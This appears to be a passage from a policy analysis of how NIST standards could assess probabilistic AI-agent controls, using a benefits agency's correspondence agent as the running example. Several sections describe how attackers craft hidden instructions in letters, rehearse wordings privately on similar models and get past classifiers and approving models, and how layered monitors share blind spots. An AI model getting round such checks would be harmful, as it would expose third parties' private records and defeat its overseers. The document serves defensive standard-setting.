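A separate class could be useful even though the proof and the numbers are weak. At present, an assessor can find AC-3 "satisfied" for the correspondence agent even if the former wife's privacy depends on an instruction to a model. If the agency had to list every such instruction it relied on, the authorizing official would at least know about that reliance. In its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026), The Box Commons, another small respondent, also asked for a separate category, "behavioral safety", because a technically secure agent can still cause great harm.

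Formal definitions could help too. Microsoft's *Formal Guide to AIOracles* (2026) says that access-control proposals for agents are hard to compare largely because they lack a shared formal foundation.

Testers can also measure whether an agent respects authorizations. *SudoBench*, a benchmark of 135 paired scenarios, changes only the authorization within each pair, not the request, so the agent should comply in one case and refuse in the other. An agent that refused everything would get half the cases wrong.

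But Nicholls's definition is too narrow, because it covers only controls inside the agent. Of the correspondence agent's five probabilistic controls, only the written instruction and the trained behaviour qualify. The input classifier, the approving model and the official are excluded because they are separate from the agent, even though they also make mistakes that an assessor needs to measure. For a standard, classifying controls by whether they have an error rate would be more useful than classifying them by location.

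The placement rule is sensible but not always possible to follow. The agency's reply crosses a trust boundary on its way to the man. The mail server can check deterministically who receives it, but deciding whether a caseworker's note concerns his former wife takes judgment. Where only norms protect a boundary, Nicholls recommends documenting it as a known risk. The official would then know about the risk but would still have to decide whether to accept it.

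### The British view

In December 2025, a month before NIST's request, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text entered on a website runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data. A language model has no such separation, so David C concluded that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated".

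He advised designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent can use, and to focus on deterministic safeguards that limit what the agent does. He endorsed a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The benefits agency would apply this rule by using the token that covers only the sender's own cases.

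David C also saw a place for probabilistic measures. Marking outside text as data can make an attack harder, and monitoring for failed tool calls can expose an attacker who is still refining the attack. But he warned buyers against products that claim to stop prompt injection completely. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he wrote, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

This blog post by a government expert is not a binding rule, but it says the agency should not give a job to an agent if a model would be the only thing preventing an attacker from causing intolerable harm.

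### Where the parties disagree

| Position | Sole barrier | Additional barrier | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No, a deterministic layer is necessary | Yes | Summaries of the agent's actions can support oversight |
| Anthropic | Hard limits should contain the damage, but NIST should not prescribe designs | Yes | Yes |
| Nicholls | Acceptable inside a trust domain, with monitoring; a known risk at a boundary | Yes | Required |
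| David C | Only if the system can tolerate the remaining risk | Yes | Yes |

None of them objects to probabilistic controls as additional barriers, and detection has broad support. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* explains that access control can't replace detection because an agent with valid credentials and legitimate permissions may still depart from its authorized purpose, and someone then has to notice and intervene.

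The main disagreement is over whether a standard should accept a probabilistic control as the only barrier, and the answer should depend on whether a written rule can prevent the harm. If it can, the evidence favours requiring the rule. Limiting the correspondence agent to the sender's own cases would be a small burden on the benefits agency, and the limit would hold however cleverly someone worded a letter. The agency could also keep its classifier, but a standard should not accept the classifier as a substitute for the limit.

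No workable rule can prevent some harms, such as the disclosure of a sentence about the former wife in a caseworker's note. If a standard did not recognize probabilistic controls, agencies would have to give up the task or keep relying on those controls without assessing them. NIST could instead accept a probabilistic control as the sole barrier, under a separate name, if the agency knew how often it failed and could tolerate the harm at that rate. NIST should not accept it under AC-3, because "satisfied" would then describe both a permission check and a model that approves 2 of every 100 improper disclosures.

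## How have federal standards handled controls with known error rates?

NIST has accepted error-prone mechanisms before, on very different terms. Biometric sign-in is the nearest precedent for an agent's controls because it helps decide who gets access and attackers try to fool it.

### Biometric sign-in

Suppose the benefits agency lets claimants sign in to its website with a fingerprint. The sensor on a claimant's phone never captures the same image twice, so the phone scores how closely the new print resembles the stored one and accepts any score above a threshold. It can make two kinds of error, accepting someone else's print (a false match) or rejecting the claimant's own (a false non-match). The false match rate corresponds to the miss rate of the agency's input classifier, and the false non-match rate corresponds to its false alarm rate. As with the classifier, adjusting the threshold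 to reduce one error rate increases the other.

The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) permits only "a limited use of biometrics" for signing in. It restricts them partly because biometric comparison is "probabilistic, whereas the other authentication factors are deterministic", and partly because the false match rate does not account for people who actively impersonate the user. Faces and fingerprints also aren't secrets, since someone can photograph a face or lift a print from a glass.

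NIST requires biometric systems to have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. A rate of 1 in 10,000 equals the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN on the first try, and NIST also allows a four-digit PIN to unlock a phone's sign-in key. NIST's caution about biometrics therefore has less to do with the error rate itself than with the conditions under which it holds.

The required rate applies to "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own finger without disguising it. In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a mask or a moulded fingerprint. NIST recommends that fewer than 7% of these attacks succeed, a limit up to 700 times the permitted false match rate. It requires facial recognition systems to try to detect fakes, but only recommends this for fingerprint and iris systems. NIST prohibits voice comparison.

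The same device therefore has a mandatory limit for ordinary impostors and a much looser, optional one for attackers. CAISI's hijacking study found a similar gap between ready-made and new attacks on an agent. If NIST had published only the 1 in 10,000 limit, buyers could easily have thought it measured resistance to forgery.

NIST recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. This limit can be more lenient because a user whom the phone wrongly rejects can try again or sign in another way.

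A system must meet the false match limit of 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group, and testers must consider sex and skin tone where these affect performance. A system could meet the limit on average and still fail it for some users. If 95% of users had a false match rate of 1 in 50,000 and the other 5% had a rate of 1 in 1,000, the average would be about 1 in 14,500, but the rate for the smaller group would be ten times the limit. NIST also requires one fixed threshold for everybody, so the threshold has to be strict enough for the group with the most false matches. The benefits agency's classifier could similarly have an acceptable average error rate but a higher one for letters in less common languages.

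The limit has become stricter as the technology has improved. It used to be 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

NIST was less exact about how sure testers must be. Biometrics Security iTC (2023), a group that writes guidance on testing biometric products, asked NIST to require the rate "with adequate confidence level". The biometrics section of the final version leaves out those words and instead refers testers to an international standard for measuring performance.

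### Failed attempts and the second factor

A low error rate gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying. NIST therefore allows a biometric system five consecutive failed attempts, or ten if it detects fakes well enough, and then requires a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with that level of detection, the system must stop accepting the biometric.

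This cap works well against a casual thief. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 50 attempts would give him about a 0.5% chance of getting in (1 − 0.9999^50). But a forger whose fake worked 7% of the time would have a 52% chance within ten attempts (1 − 0.93^10), before the delays began. The 52% is only a rough figure, because real attempts with the same fake are not independent, but it shows that the cap can't make up for weak resistance to fakes.

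NIST closes most of that gap by also requiring agencies to pair any biometric with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a cryptographic key. A forger abroad with a perfect copy of a user's fingerprint would still need that user's phone or security key. NIST recommends comparing fingerprints on the user's own device, because an attack on a central system could affect many more people.

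If a thief has the phone, however, the biometric may be the only remaining protection. NIST accepts this, and its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the web edition of the same rules, requires the service to be able to invalidate the phone as soon as the owner reports it missing. The service must also offer a way to sign in without biometrics, so a false non-match should not lock anyone out permanently.

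NIST has already dealt with consent fatigue in sign-in approvals. Some services used to show one number on the computer and another on the phone, and ask the user to approve the sign-in if they matched. Attackers sent repeated requests until somebody approved one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts this method. The user now has to transfer the code from one device to the other, usually by typing it, which she can't do without looking at it. The benefits agency could apply the same principle to its "send" button, for example by making the official select the claimant's name before the reply goes out. That would show that the official had looked at the name, but not that she had read the reply.

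Outside auditors can check identity services against NIST's rules. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies these services, has published criteria for the new edition.

### Random numbers

Software makes encryption keys from random numbers, and an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The randomness has to come from something unpredictable, such as electrical noise in a chip. NIST's *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (SP 800-90B, 2018) covers how to test such hardware.

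The designer of an entropy source first states how unpredictable its output is, in bits of min-entropy. If the most likely value of a sample has probability p, the min-entropy is −log₂ p. If p is 1/4, for example, each sample has two bits of min-entropy, and an attacker who always guesses the most likely value is right a quarter of the time. The designer must also explain where the unpredictability comes from and list the conditions, such as temperature and voltage, under which the claim holds.

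An accredited laboratory then checks the claim with at least a million samples from normal operation, plus 1,000 samples from each of 1,000 restarts. Restarts are included because a source can look random over a long run but begin in much the same way each time. The lowest estimate counts, even if the designer claimed more, and the source fails if the restart data give less than half the initial estimate.

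Designers may add more noise sources, but NIST does not count the extra randomness, because the sources may depend on each other in ways that are hard to measure. The same caution would suit the benefits agency's layered classifiers and reviewers, because they may miss the same cases.

A source that passes in the laboratory can still fail later, so it must run health tests at startup and throughout operation. NIST provides two tests. The repetition count test raises an alarm if one value repeats too many times in a row. For a source with two bits per sample, the cutoff is 11 identical values, because the chance that the next ten samples all match the first is at most (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. The adaptive proportion test counts how often a value appears in a longer stretch. For the same source, it raises an alarm at 177 appearances in 512 samples, where even the most likely value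 should appear only about 128 times.

NIST recommends a false alarm probability between 2^−20 and 2^−40, or roughly one in a million to one in a trillion, and accepts lower ones. After a persistent failure, the source must stop producing output.

NIST (2023) explained in conference slides that a test with extremely few false alarms "can't detect much", and that a false alarm is a reliability problem, whereas a silent failure is a security problem. SP 800-90B gives the example of a source that drops from eight bits of entropy per sample to four, which the repetition count test takes about a million samples to detect. Hill (2024), in *The SP 800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs*, found that NIST's procedure for setting the alarm levels makes both approved health tests weak for most designs, although designers may choose better levels.

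A designer who replaces these tests with her own must meet a minimum detection rate. For example, if the source's min-entropy falls by half, her tests must have at least a 50% chance of detecting the drop within 50,000 samples. NIST has set no comparable figure for AI agent monitors.

### Prime numbers

An RSA key, which people use to sign documents electronically, contains two secret prime numbers of at least 1,024 bits, or about 300 digits. Software finds them by picking large random numbers and testing whether each is prime. The usual test, Miller-Rabin, repeats a calculation in rounds, using a new random number each time. A prime passes every round, while a composite number, which is the product of smaller ones, has at most a one-in-four chance of passing any given round.

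The chance that a composite number passes t rounds is at most 4^−t. Fifty rounds lower this bound to 2^−100, or about one in 10^30, and more rounds lower it further. Mathematicians have proved the bound, so nobody has to estimate it from test results.

NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (FIPS 186-5) sets error targets for primality testing from 2^−100 down to 2^−144, depending on the strength of the key. It requires only four rounds of testing to reach 2^−100 for a 1,024-bit prime, although the guaranteed bound after four rounds is 4^−4, or 1 in 256. Four rounds are enough because most large composites fail the test far more often than the bound guarantees, so software that picks candidates at random will almost never encounter one that passes as often as the bound allows.

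That reasoning no longer works if an attacker supplies the number, because the attacker can look for a composite that passes unusually often. Four rounds then guarantee only the 1 in 256 limit. NIST warns about this in an appendix. Someone generating a prime wants to know the probability that a number that passed is composite, while someone checking another person's number may care more about the probability that a composite passes. With 50 rounds, the 2^−100 limit applies to both probabilities.

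The test is the same in both situations, but the guarantee differs by a factor of more than 10^27 because of who chose the input. A miss rate for the benefits agency's approving model is ambiguous in the same way unless the vendor says whether the test letters came from ordinary claimants or attackers.

Repetition is effective against an attacker here because he has to commit to a number before the software draws its random values, so he can't pick one that will make the rounds fail together. Running the approving model repeatedly doesn't give the same protection against what it systematically misses.

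NIST also considered the harm an error would do. A composite in one person's RSA key affects only that person, who would soon notice because the signatures would almost certainly fail to verify. In the older DSA system, a group of users could share the faulty number. NIST recommends adding a Lucas test for more assurance, and no known composite passes both tests. It also approves methods for constructing numbers that are certain to be prime.

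### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects people whose data go into published statistics. Suppose the benefits agency publishes the number of claimants in each county. Someone who knows which of the other residents of a small county are claimants could use the exact total to work out whether one neighbour is too. The agency can prevent this by adding random noise to each total.

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much the published result can reveal about one person. Adding or removing that person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the result reveals very little about that person. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148, so the guarantee is weak.

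NIST's 2025 guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, SP 800-226, do not set a maximum ε but focus on what can make a stated value misleading. For example, an agency might choose ε = 0.1 to protect each payment, but a claimant who receives 12 payments a year is then protected only at ε = 1.2. The claimant's data could change the probability of any published result by a factor of up to 3.3, compared with 1.1 for a single payment. Publishing more statistics from the same data also weakens the protection. Programming errors can break the guarantee, and adding noise to the published totals does not help if an intruder can read the original records.

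A vendor's miss rate needs similar scrutiny. If the rate is 2% per draft reply, a claimant whose file the agent uses for 12 replies faces more than a 2% risk.

### Malware, intrusions and spam

SP 800-53 gives no error rates for the filters that federal agencies use most. SI-3 requires protection against malicious code, SI-4 requires monitoring for attacks, and SI-8 requires spam filtering. SI-3 and SI-4 are in all three baselines, and SI-8 is in the moderate and high ones.

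All three controls depend on detectors that make mistakes. SI-3 requires agencies to deal with false positives, and an optional addition to SI-8 calls for spam filters that learn from experience. Agencies must keep malware and spam protection up to date, scan for malware at intervals they choose, and decide what happens when a scanner finds something. But none of the controls includes a blank for agencies to fill in with the share of malware, intrusions or spam that the detector must catch.

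An optional addition to SI-3 requires the agency to test the scanner by introducing a known harmless sample and checking that the scanner reports it. This shows that the scanner is running and that its alerts reach someone, but not how much new malware it would miss.

A likely reason the catalogue includes no detection rate is that malware authors revise their programs until they get past the scanners, so any rate would soon be out of date. File permissions and network rules still restrict malware that gets through. In most cases these filters are therefore additional barriers or detectors, and omitting the rate does limited damage.

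The benefits agency's input classifier resembles a spam filter. If the agency listed it under SI-8, an assessor could record "satisfied" without asking for a miss rate. That would be reasonable for uploads to a stranger's website, where the classifier is only an additional barrier, but not for disclosures in the reply, where it is part of the only barrier.

### The terms compared

| Mechanism | Error figure | Test method | Operating conditions | Checks while running | Companion controls |
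|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric sign-in | False matches: 1 in 10,000 or better (required). False non-matches below 5% and accepted fakes below 7% (recommended) | Trials under international standards | False match limit holds for every demographic group, against impostors who make no effort | Delays and a cap on failed attempts | Physical authenticator; a way to sign in without biometrics |
| Entropy source | Claimed min-entropy, reduced to the lowest estimate | At least a million samples and 1,000 restarts | Range of temperature, voltage and other conditions that the designer lists | Health tests; output stops after a persistent failure | Software that turns the raw output into usable random numbers |
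| Primality test | 2^−100 to 2^−144 | Mathematical proof | Candidates chosen at random, unless software runs more rounds | None, but signatures from a faulty key almost always fail | Optional Lucas test, or provable primes instead |
| Differential privacy | ε, with no maximum | Mathematical proof, plus checks of the software | Depends on what counts as one person's data | Running total of ε across publications | Access control on the original records |
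| Malware, intrusion and spam detection | None | Assessor checks that the tools are in place and working | None set | Updates, scans and alerts | The other controls in the baseline |

NIST requires a specific maximum error rate where a proof supports it or where the test conditions exclude a determined attacker. It only recommends a number for forged fingerprints and gives none for malware. An agent's controls against prompt injection also face determined attackers, so these precedents give little support for copying the 1 in 10,000 limit.

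### Where the analogy breaks

The theory behind a primality test explains why it errs and how often. The designer of an entropy source can at least explain the noise physically. Nobody can similarly explain why a language model obeys one hidden instruction and ignores another, so the agency has to measure the approving model's miss rate because it can't calculate it. Biometric error rates also have to be measured, but testers can recruit ordinary people to act as impostors. Attackers invent hidden instructions, so there is no natural population of them to sample.

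A forger also has to present each fake to a sensor that counts his failures, while a letter-writer can practise in private. He can buy access to the same model, or a similar one, try thousands of wordings, and send the agency only the one that worked. The agency sees a single letter, so a cap on failed attempts never takes effect. Practising on a different model may be enough, since many attacks in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed worked on several models.

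An attacker also gains more from deceiving the approving model than from faking a fingerprint. A moulded fingerprint opens one person's phone, but wording that deceives the model may work in every letter the agency receives until somebody notices.

Operating conditions are harder to define for an agent than for a chip. A chip designer can promise a certain entropy between 0 and 70 degrees, and anyone can check the temperature. The agency could specify the languages, lengths and subjects of the letters its agent handles, which would help with honest mistakes. But an attacker can write a letter that meets every specification and still contains an untested instruction.

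Test results also become outdated sooner for AI models than for noise sources. NIST expects a noise source to behave the same way over time and requires the laboratory to record which hardware and software versions it tested. An AI developer may replace its model several times a year.

NIST's rule that a biometric must be paired with a physical authenticator is the hardest to apply to AI agents. The agency has deterministic controls to pair with the probabilistic ones for some of the agent's tasks, but it has none that can recognise a sentence about the former wife in her ex-husband's file. If NIST applied the rule strictly, the agent could not write replies from caseworkers' notes.

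NIST has made an exception for sign-in codes sent over the telephone network, such as by text message, because some public services still need this weak method. It classes the method as a "restricted" authenticator. An organisation that uses it must assess and accept the risk, and acknowledge that the risk will probably grow. The organisation must also warn users, offer them at least one unrestricted alternative, and have a plan for when NIST no longer accepts the method.

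The benefits agency could similarly warn claimants, let them ask for a reply from a person, and plan how it would manage without the agent. But a choice of sign-in method mainly protects the user who makes it, whereas with the agent the man would choose who answers his letter and his former wife would bear the risk.

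## What evidence should a standard require before accepting a control?

Suppose the vendor of the approving model improves it and tells the benefits agency that it now "fails less than once in 10,000". That equals NIST's limit for false fingerprint matches, but the authorizing official can't use the figure yet because the vendor could have arrived at it in several ways, some of which would leave claimants badly protected.

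### What the claim has to specify

A failure could mean approving any draft that mentions a third person, or only a draft that gives away a whole record. A score that combines both kinds of failure can hide the difference. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, weights each violation by severity at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, then multiplies the average weight by the share of runs with a violation. An agent with a minor violation in 4 out of 100 runs therefore gets the same safety score as one with a severe violation in 1 out of 100. The study leaves this score out of its overall reliability rating so that good results elsewhere can't mask rare disasters. For access control, it would be safer to report a separate rate for each harm.

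The unit used to report a failure rate also matters. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is improper and the approving model misses 2% of those. One reply in 50,000 then discloses a record, so the vendor can truthfully claim less than one failure in 10,000 replies even though the model misses one improper draft in 50. At 10,000 replies a day, the agency would disclose a record about every five days. If the agency switched to an agent that wrote ten times as many improper drafts, the rate would rise to one reply in 5,000 with the same approving model. The official needs the rate per improper draft to judge the control and the rate per reply to judge the system.

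A low error rate per action can add up to a higher error rate per task. If the agent makes 30 database queries to answer a letter, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the wrong record, the agent will open a wrong record for about 0.3% of letters.

The test letters also have to resemble the agency's mail. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stressed that a program's failure rate is specific to the environment it runs in, and that nobody knew how to convert a rate from one environment to another. A rate measured on a bank's correspondence is therefore weak evidence about letters from benefit claimants.

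The result applies only to the configuration the vendor tested, which includes the model's version, its written instructions, the threshold for blocking a draft, and the documents it receives. An agency may not be able to see all of this from outside. NIST asked in its January request what documentation from model developers would help organisations that build agents on their models.

Lastly, the vendor has to disclose whether anyone tried to deceive the model, what they knew about the model and how long they tried. A usable claim for ordinary mail might read: "Version 4.2, with the agency's own instructions and threshold, approves fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the drafts that disclose another person's record, when the letters are a random sample of the agency's mail and nobody is attacking." The vendor would need a separate claim about attacks.

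### How many tests are enough?

If a control fails each test independently with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n and fails at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, starts from the same formula.

A tester who has seen no failures in n tests can calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. For 95% confidence, she solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, the failure rate at which all n tests would pass only 5% of the time. The answer is close to 3/n, so after 100 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3%.

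| Claimed maximum failure rate | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 |

To support its claim, the vendor therefore needs to test the model on about 30,000 improper drafts, and the model must reject all of them. A model with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass this test only 5% of the time, and even one with a tenth of that rate would fail about a quarter of the time. A vendor who expects an occasional miss should plan a larger test that allows for one or two.

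A vendor could also get a clean result by repeating the evaluation until the model passes. A model with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. If the vendor repeated the 299 tests 20 times, with a fresh set of drafts each time, the chance of at least one clean result would be about 64%. To prevent this, a standard could require vendors to register the test plan in advance and report every run.

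Repairs raise a similar problem. If the model misses a draft after 20,000 tests and the vendor retrains it, the earlier tests were of a different model. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make a program. On that reasoning, the test count should restart from zero.

### Repeated attempts and several layers

The same formula shows how the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of attempts. If a control fails 1% of the time, that chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, over 100 independent attempts. If it fails 1 in 10,000 times, the chance is about 1% over 100 attempts and 63% over 10,000. The agency receives 10,000 letters a day, so it would reach 63% in one day if every letter were an attempt.

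The benefit of a second layer depends on how often it misses the same attacks as the first. If the input classifier and the approving model each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the second layer adds nothing. If they never miss the same attack, none gets past both. The two miss rates are the same in all three cases, so the official can't determine from them which case he has.

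Independence is hard to achieve even with separately built layers. Littlewood and Strigini discuss programs that different teams wrote for the same task, in the hope that one would work when another failed. Experiments showed an improvement over a single program, but much less than independence would have produced. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose one attack in five is hard, and each layer misses half of the hard attacks but catches all the easy ones. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks. Even if the layers' misses on the hard attacks are independent, a quarter of those attacks get past both. That is 5% of all attacks, five times the 1% expected from multiplying the two overall miss rates.

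*Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, still found clear evidence that diversity brings some improvement. For a standard, this means a vendor should send the same inputs through all the layers together and count what gets through, rather than multiply miss rates from separate tests.

### When test cases resemble each other

The formula 3/n requires independent tests, but AI testers often run each case several times or write many cases from one template. Suppose the vendor reaches 30,000 tests by submitting 300 drafts 100 times each. If the model always treats a given draft the same way, repeating it adds no information. The vendor effectively has 300 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

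The effective sample size usually lies between the number of drafts and the number of tests. Survey statisticians estimate it as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of tests, m is the number of tests in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With 100 submissions per draft and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 tests are equivalent to about 2,750 independent tests, and the bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 900. If no test fails, ρ can't be estimated because the results don't vary, so the cautious choice is to count each draft as one test.

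In the Trajectory Labs tests of auto mode, the 720 failed attempts on each model came from only 72 scenarios. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent and about 4% if the scenario alone decided the outcome.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the same questions can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy very precise, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having chosen those questions. The benefits agency needs generalized accuracy because it cares about letters it hasn't received yet.

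NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It can separate variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. NIST tried it on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one of word problems about small tables and the other of logical arguments. The models answered each word problem fairly consistently, but some problems were much harder than others. On the logical arguments, their answers to the same question varied more, and the questions differed less in difficulty. If tests of a security control showed the pattern seen in the word problems, that would suggest systematic failures that an attacker could reuse. The method often gives narrower margins of error, but it requires more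 assumptions about the data, and a test with no failures provides very little information for its estimates.

A related draft, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March, and NIST does not seem to have issued a final version. The voluntary practices apply to agents as well as language models, but NIST cautions that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of test.

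Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praised the structure of NIST's draft but asked for more on reliability. NIST's draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, along with rewording the instructions, changing data formats and simulating faults. It also asked that evaluators report the worst outcomes as well as the average. NIST's draft already suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item. An official should welcome that advice, because those results would reveal the two drafts in 100 that get through every time.

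NIST has also drafted *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals. Its scope includes agents. The agency could use it to decide what to measure before working out how many letters it needs.

### What can a vendor report about attacks?

This arithmetic doesn't give the chance that an attacker will succeed. A clean run of 30,000 letters supports a claim about ordinary letters because the test letters were sampled from them at random, but an attacker chooses his letter deliberately. If one wording in a billion causes the approving model to accept something it should reject, a random test of that size would almost certainly miss it, while an attacker who can search for that wording needs to find it only once.

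The formula for repeated attempts is also unreliable, because it holds only if every attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed, while one who keeps sending a wording that the model always rejects will never succeed, whatever the average success rate.

Testers can measure how often a particular group of attackers succeeds with a stated amount of effort. For that rate to mean anything, the report has to give the effort in attempts, working hours and computing power, and describe the testers' skill. It also has to disclose what they knew about the defence, whether they could see its scores, and whether they developed their attacks against this version or reused old ones. Finally, it has to specify whether an attack counts as a success if the agent reports it afterwards.

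The testers should know how the defence works, because a real attacker may find out, and they should have time to revise their attacks. In CAISI's hijacking study and the tests by Nasr and colleagues, those conditions turned a reassuring result into an alarming one. The testers should also be independent of the vendor. A vendor's team has less reason to keep attacking after the defence has held for a week, and it may test with the same kinds of attack it used in training.

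Suppose the benefits agency hires such a team and gives it 40 scenarios, each with a different record to extract. The report might look like this:

| Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios in which the testers obtained the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 40 |
| 10 | 1 of 40 |
| 100 | 5 of 40 |
| 1,000 | 11 of 40 |

A vendor would prefer to quote the top row. Because the test had only 40 scenarios, even that row can't support an upper bound below about 7% for a single attempt, and the bound applies only to attackers like those tested. The official should give more weight to the bottom row, because an attacker can practise in private.

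If the testers never succeed, they should report how much effort they spent. "No record obtained in 400 hours by four experienced testers who knew the design" is more informative than a success rate of 0%, because an official can compare 400 hours with what a record would be worth to a stalker or a fraudster.

Reusing known attacks is cheaper and can expose a weak control quickly, but the choice of attacks matters. In the Gray Swan competition, CAISI found that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. If a vendor's model withstands a collection of attacks that worked on weak models, that is very little evidence that it is robust. The competition averaged roughly 20,000 attempts per model, far more than most agencies could pay for.

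Attack tests should also take place in a realistic setting. The Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to consider enabling them in highly realistic production environments. The benefits agency could give testers a copy of its mail and case systems filled with invented claimants, so that a successful attack would harm nobody.

NIST has no detailed guidance of this kind for attack tests on agents. The international best-practice document on AI evaluation from NAAIMES (2026) also excludes red-team testing, in which people or software attack a system to find its weaknesses. For agent evaluations, it refers readers to AI 800-2, among other sources. An agency can therefore find published advice on benchmark statistics more easily than on how much effort an attack test should involve.

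### How reliable are agents when nobody attacks them?

Some of the most systematic evidence on ordinary failures comes from the Princeton study, which deliberately left out attacks. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and handle files. They also used 26 tasks from τ-bench, where agents serve airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were.

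The study measures each task's consistency as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the agent's success rate over the five runs. A task that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, while a task that it completes three times out of five scores 0.04. The conference version corrects an error in how an earlier preprint calculated this measure, so scores from the two versions may not be comparable.

Accuracy rose considerably over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had completed in another run. Most handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

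The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation. A language model judged the violations, so the counts include its mistakes.

The results cover two benchmarks, with one software setup for each. The newest models in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have released stronger ones since. Errors in the tests can also distort the results. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, leaving 26, agents' confidence matched their results better, because the faulty answer key had marked some confident, correct answers as wrong.

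Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) presented an earlier version of this work, covering 14 models, to NIST. It argues that unreliability is a security problem even without an attacker. For example, an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts is enforcing the airline's access policy inconsistently.

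The filing is best known for its statement that autonomous operation in critical infrastructure, or where failure could be catastrophic, "will likely require" reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. The researchers thought no agent at the time came close to that. Wallsten and Oh Lam listed the figure in their summary of the filings. It is a judgement that draws on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers did not derive it from agent data or ask NIST to make it a limit. They wanted thresholds to depend on the use, with stricter ones where no person checks the agent's work.

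A standard that required this range would also need to specify the details missing from the vendor's claim, including the unit being measured and what counts as a failure. If the unit were a reply, 99.9% would allow the benefits agency ten failures a day and 99.999% would allow one every ten days. Unless the standard defined failure, those could be anything from a wrong date to a disclosed record.

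The benchmarks in the study are also far too small to demonstrate such rates. An agent that completed all 165 GAIA tasks could still have a failure rate of 1.8%, and one that completed all 26 airline tasks could have a rate of almost 11%. Demonstrating a 99.9% success rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent tasks without a failure, and 99.999% would take about 300,000.

### What testing alone can't show

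Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants struggled to verify very low failure rates through testing long before AI agents existed. Civil aviation commonly required less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

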